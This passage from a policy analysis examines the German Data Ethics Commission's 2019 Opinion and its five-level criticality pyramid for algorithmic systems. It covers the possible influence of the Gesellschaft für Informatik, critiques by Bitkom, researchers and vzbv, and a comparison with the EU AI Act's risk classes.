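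Martini's report for vzbv is at least as close to the commission's criteria. Several of his criteria, such as the number of people affected, recur in the commission's account of severity. Martini was a member of the commission, and vzbv also had a seat. vzbv's May 2019 position paper, *Algorithmenkontrolle*, has a chapter on a "risk test" for ADM systems, followed by one on regulatory instruments. The commission therefore had advocates of risk-based regulation among its members and did not need GI to suggest it.

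GI's two main themes, discrimination and correctness, both appear in the Opinion. The commission wanted procedural rules to ensure that results are correct and lawful, and it thought lawmakers should consider extending anti-discrimination law to automated decisions. It also wanted protection for groups whose shared characteristics the law does not yet cover. But discrimination was on the political agenda before GI's study appeared. Krafft and Zweig note that the coalition agreement of early 2018 already contained a promise to make algorithmic decisions open to checking, particularly for unlawful discrimination. That promise could equally have led to the recommendation on audit standards.

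The competence centre resembles the "digital agency" that the SVRV and then GI's study had called for, but it would mainly support other supervisors rather than advise companies and the public. The commission's recommendations on algorithmic systems did not include GI's proposal to register every ADM system. The nearest equivalents are labelling and disclosure to supervisors, which normally apply only from level 2.

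It is not settled whether the full Opinion cites GI's study or Krafft and Zweig's report. The official short version names neither, but it has no footnotes or bibliography, so this doesn't show that the full text omits them. In her article in FIfF-Kommunikation, Hansen cites page 177 of the full text for the pyramid and page 162 for the kinds of decision, so the notes around those pages are the obvious place to check. A footnote crediting GI for a particular audit method or quality requirement would document influence on that passage, while a mention in a long list of literature would show only that someone on the commission or in its secretariat knew the study existed.

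## Reactions to the Opinion and its later use

No formal statement by GI on the Opinion or its criticality pyramid has been found, though one may exist. On the day the commission presented its report, Bitkom attacked the proposals on algorithms and vzbv welcomed them. Several researchers liked the approach but had doubts about putting it into practice. The EU later passed an AI law with graded duties, and Christiane Wendehorst, a co-chair of the commission, thinks the legislators followed the pyramid.

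### GI and its members

If GI did comment on the Opinion, it most likely did so in its press releases, its magazine Informatik Spektrum, its statements on EU regulation or its notices, such as *Mitteilungen der Gesellschaft für Informatik 260. Folge* (2019). If it did not comment, that would be weak evidence that it had no influence on the Opinion. GI had publicised its 2018 study, so it had some reason to point out any of its ideas that appeared in the Opinion, but many organisations with an interest in a 240-page report never comment on it.

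No comment from anyone speaking as a GI member has turned up either, including from Wolfgang Wahlster, the only commission member with a documented tie to GI. Marit Hansen spoke in November 2019 about what the Opinion means for computer scientists, but her talk was for FIfF, a different association, and her views are not a GI position.

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) kept working on the subject. It publishes a list of papers from ExamAI, a project on testing and auditing AI. The list includes a 2021 GI publication on using technical standards to reduce safety and discrimination risks, co-written by Daniel Krupka, who had worked on the 2018 study. It also includes a 2020 article by Krafft, Zweig and König on regulating algorithmic decisions in different applications. GI was therefore linked to Krafft and Zweig by then. These papers came after the Opinion, so they can't have influenced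 it.

### Bitkom's objections

On 23 October 2019 Bitkom (2019) warned of "Regulierungswut", a mania for regulation. It argued that the commission had put almost all algorithms under suspicion when it should have singled out a narrow category of dangerous ones. Its president, Achim Berg, said that route planning, weather forecasts and music recommendations hardly ever discriminate against anyone or put lives at risk. Bitkom considered a risk assessment for every algorithm unnecessary and, given their number, impossible. It thought existing law was sufficient in most cases.

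The commission had asked for a risk assessment only for systems at level 2 or above, and most of Berg's examples would probably fall below that. He still has a point, because someone must take at least a quick look at each system to decide that it belongs at level 1, though this is far less work than a full assessment.

Bitkom (2020) followed up in April with a 46-page statement that goes through the recommendations in order. It called the pyramid an interesting approach in principle and supported adapting rules to risk, but criticized nearly every aspect of the execution.

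Much of Bitkom's criticism concerns the drinks machine, the commission's example for level 1. Bitkom feared that even washing machines and vending machines would now need regulation. This misreads recommendation 39, which Bitkom reprints and which exempts applications with little or no potential for harm from any special control. Bitkom also asked whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine needs supervision if that is the benchmark for harmlessness, and this question is harder to dismiss. The commission's next example is an online shop that adjusts prices to supply and demand without personalising them. The commission rated its potential for harm as usually small but still above the threshold, since the prices could conceal discrimination. A lot of ordinary software falls between these two examples.

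Bitkom also found the levels too vague to apply. It asked how a company should distinguish "some" potential for harm from "regular or significant" or "serious" potential, and found levels 3 and 4 especially hard to separate. In recommendation 37, the commission leaves the criteria to the legislature without specifying where the boundaries should run.

Another complaint was that the commission considered only possible harm, not its likelihood. This is wrong, because the commission's English summary names both likelihood and severity, although the recommendations on the individual levels mention only the potential for harm.

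Bitkom had a stronger argument when it asked for a comparison with how people make the decision now and how often they get it wrong. Recommendations 36 to 43, which set out the pyramid, don't call for this comparison. If a credit model discriminated slightly, but less than the loan officers it would replace, the pyramid could subject the model to an approval procedure while the officers carried on as before.

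Bitkom, the industry association, also wanted assessors to consider whether people can contest a decision. This is close to Krafft and Zweig's re-evaluation, so Bitkom was closer to the two computer scientists on this point than the commission was.

Another objection was that small companies and start-ups would pay relatively more for risk assessments than large ones. Bitkom also asked who would receive the level 4 disclosures and how companies could protect trade secrets. Recommendation 41 answers the first question by extending disclosure as far as publication, but it doesn't mention trade secrets.

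As an alternative, Bitkom suggested three steps:

1. The law would permit clearly uncritical uses outright.
2. Uses in the grey area would be legal if the operator took adequate technical and organisational precautions. With a code of conduct for the sector, they would count as uncritical.
3. The law would forbid clearly critical uses, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban.

This is simpler than the pyramid but has the same difficulty, because someone still has to decide which uses are clearly critical. It would also let industry codes settle most of the contested cases. Bitkom represents companies that would bear the costs of regulation, so its estimate of those costs calls for some caution. Business was not united, since the Federation of German Industries had a seat on the commission and joined the consensus.

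### The researchers' doubts

The Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* collects comments from five researchers, most of them favourable. None of the five mentions GI.

Matthias Kettemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg praised the report but regretted that the commission had concentrated on law and regulation. He thought it had put less emphasis on computer scientists' knowledge of the variety of algorithms and the impossibility of predicting how people will use them. Tobias Keber, a professor of media law, similarly thought the recommendations on data reflected the data protection perspective a little too clearly. These were impressions formed soon after publication, but they are consistent with lawyers being the largest group on the commission, and they are slight evidence against the idea that computer scientists dominated the result.

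Kettemann also warned that a single EU regulation for every sector could end up very abstract. The commission had partly anticipated this by planning additional rules for each sector, though these would then have to contain most of the concrete requirements.

Christian Grimme, who works on information systems in Münster, called the approach valid but asked how anyone would carry it out. Grimme asked who sets the levels, whether that process is democratically legitimate, and whether inspectors should examine the algorithm or the data if a system's behaviour depends on its data. Leaving the criteria to the legislature answers the question about legitimacy reasonably well, and assessing the whole system means examining both the algorithm and the data. Grimme still lacked a method for doing this with very complex systems, which the proposed competence centre might have developed.

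He was more sceptical about labelling social bots, automated accounts that pass for people. An operator who wants to deceive will not label a bot, and can run it anonymously from outside Europe. A platform can label only the bots it detects, and it can delete any dangerous ones it finds, so labels would end up mainly on harmless bots, where they are of little use. The commission's recommendation exempts voices that people expect to be mechanical, such as station announcements, but this exemption doesn't help against deliberate deception.

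Tobias Matzner, a professor of media, algorithms and society in Paderborn, doubted that five simple levels could capture the many differences between data, users and settings. He expected that more elaborate instruments would be necessary and noted that the commission had partly done this itself by setting special requirements for courts and media platforms. Recommendation 39 presents the five levels only as a first step, so he and the commission disagree less than it seems. Anne Riechert, a professor of data protection law in Frankfurt, by contrast considered the concept detailed enough for practical use.

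### vzbv's support and its scorecards

vzbv (2019) said the recommendations could minimise the risks of AI and ADM while making use of the opportunities. In vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2019), the federation turned them into a list of tasks for the German government. Its head had sat on the commission, so it was partly praising its own work. It also argued that the commission's balanced membership made the recommendations a broad social consensus. Bitkom's reaction suggests that the consensus was narrower than that.

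vzbv then checked what governments did with the advice. For vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), dated 29 April, it chose ten topics that matter to consumers and compared each with the plans of the German government and the European Commission. It rated them on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented" and noted whether work had begun. Two topics came out as partly implemented, five as hardly implemented and three as not implemented. The scale has no stated thresholds, and six months was very little time, so the reasons vzbv gives are more informative than the ratings.

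vzbv's reasons concentrate on the European Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020, a discussion paper that proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. vzbv called this approach binary because a system either counted as high-risk or did not, and it objected that the category covered only certain sectors. In its October update, vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), it repeated that both governments remained well behind the Opinion, apparently under strong pressure from business.

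A year later the European Commission had published its draft of the AI Act. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) acknowledged that the draft had several risk classes but still found it too narrow. Table.Media's *VZBV criticizes incomplete implementation of DEK recommendations* (2021) described the overall findings as mixed. Six of the ten topics concern algorithmic systems directly:

| Recommendation | Rating, April 2020 | vzbv's finding, October 2021 |
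|---|---|---|
| Graded regulation by risk | Hardly implemented | Several classes, but too few bans and too few high-risk uses |
| Labelling | Hardly implemented | Draft duty for systems that interact with people, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes |
| Individual explanation of a decision | Not implemented | No such duty in the draft |
| Published risk assessment | Not implemented | Information for operators and authorities, but no duty to publish |
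| Documentation and logging | Partly implemented | Duties in the draft, but for too few systems |
| Competence centre | Not implemented | No German initiative; a new market surveillance authority might fill the role |

The competence centre and the documentation duties are among the recommendations closest to GI's work. According to vzbv, Germany had not created the centre two years after the Opinion, although the government could have done so without waiting for the EU.

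### Wendehorst's judgement of 2024

Wendehorst reached a much more positive conclusion in her January 2024 talk *Datenethikkommission revisited*. She said that governments and legislators had addressed the overwhelming majority of the 75 recommendations in some form. The EU had done most of this, while in Germany almost nothing had happened without strong pressure from interest groups. In her view, EU legislators had taken their theoretical concepts from the commission, including the criticality pyramid and the idea of rights in data that several parties generate together.

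Wendehorst's verdict and vzbv's conflict less than they seem to, because they used different tests. Wendehorst counted all the recommendations, had two more years of legislation to look at, and asked whether someone had addressed a topic, while vzbv asked whether the rules matched what the commission wanted. In her slides, she lists several subjects as unsolved, such as digital inheritance and who is legally responsible for what an AI does. She also shows that the EU chose a different model for data trustees, which manage data on people's behalf.

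As co-chair, Wendehorst has an interest in seeing the commission's influence, so her claim about the pyramid needs support from elsewhere. The White Paper provides some, because in it the European Commission cites the German commission's call for a five-level system that runs from no regulation to a complete ban. EU officials therefore knew of the pyramid by February 2020, but they preferred a simpler scheme at the time. In its reply to the White Paper, the German federal government asked for a somewhat finer scale, according to vzbv, and the draft of April 2021 had one.

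This sequence makes Wendehorst's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. Graded schemes existed elsewhere, and Bitkom had cited Canada's tool for assessing algorithms as a more differentiated example. Showing that the EU drew on the pyramid in particular would require drafting papers or testimony from the officials involved.

Wendehorst doubted that the Opinion was worth updating, since events had overtaken almost all of it. She thought a new commission would need a new mandate and additional expertise, above all from the social sciences, and didn't name computer science as a gap.

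### The AI Act and the five levels

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Like the pyramid, it increases duties with risk and aims to impose no burden where there is none, as MMKH's *Prüfungsrecht mit Hochrisikosystemen* (2025) explains in slides on examination law. It has four risk classes, which correspond only roughly to the commission's five levels:

| Commission's level | Nearest class in the Act | Main difference |
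|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal risk | The Act covers only AI, so a simple drinks machine falls outside it altogether |
| 2 | Transparency duties | Operators must inform people, but need not publish a risk assessment |
| 3 | High risk | Providers usually check their own systems; the commission considered official approval |
| 4 | High risk | No separate class, and no live interface for supervisors |
| 5 | Prohibited practices | A fixed list of bans; military systems are outside the Act |

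Because the Act excludes military systems, its prohibited practices do not include autonomous weapons, Hansen's example for level 5. Dynamic pricing, her example for levels 2 to 4, is also mostly absent from the high-risk list, apart from pricing in life and health insurance. vzbv had criticised this gap in the draft, arguing that systems that decide who gets an offer, and on what terms, can do serious financial harm.

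For job adverts the Act is stricter than Krafft and Zweig's class 2, since it lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use.

Two of the Act's duties also resemble earlier proposals. Providers must register most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, which is closer to Krafft and Zweig's view of registration than to the general duty in GI's study. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, which vzbv had noted was missing from the draft. These similarities do not show where the legislators got the ideas.

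Weindauer and von Janowski (2024), in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, note that the Act regulates applications rather than the technology as such, which was also the commission's principle. But they list general-purpose AI separately from the four classes. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a birthday card or sort job applications, and its developer can't foresee every use. The pyramid rates systems in their context of use, so the model itself has no obvious place in it. In hindsight, Kettemann seems to have been right to complain in 2019 that the commission had underplayed how unpredictable the use of algorithms is.

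The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as machinery, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. As of late 2026, it remains to be confirmed whether Parliament and the member states passed that amendment in time. If they did, the part of the Act that corresponds to levels 3 and 4 does not bind anyone yet. If they didn't, the duties for listed uses such as job advertising have applied since August 2026.
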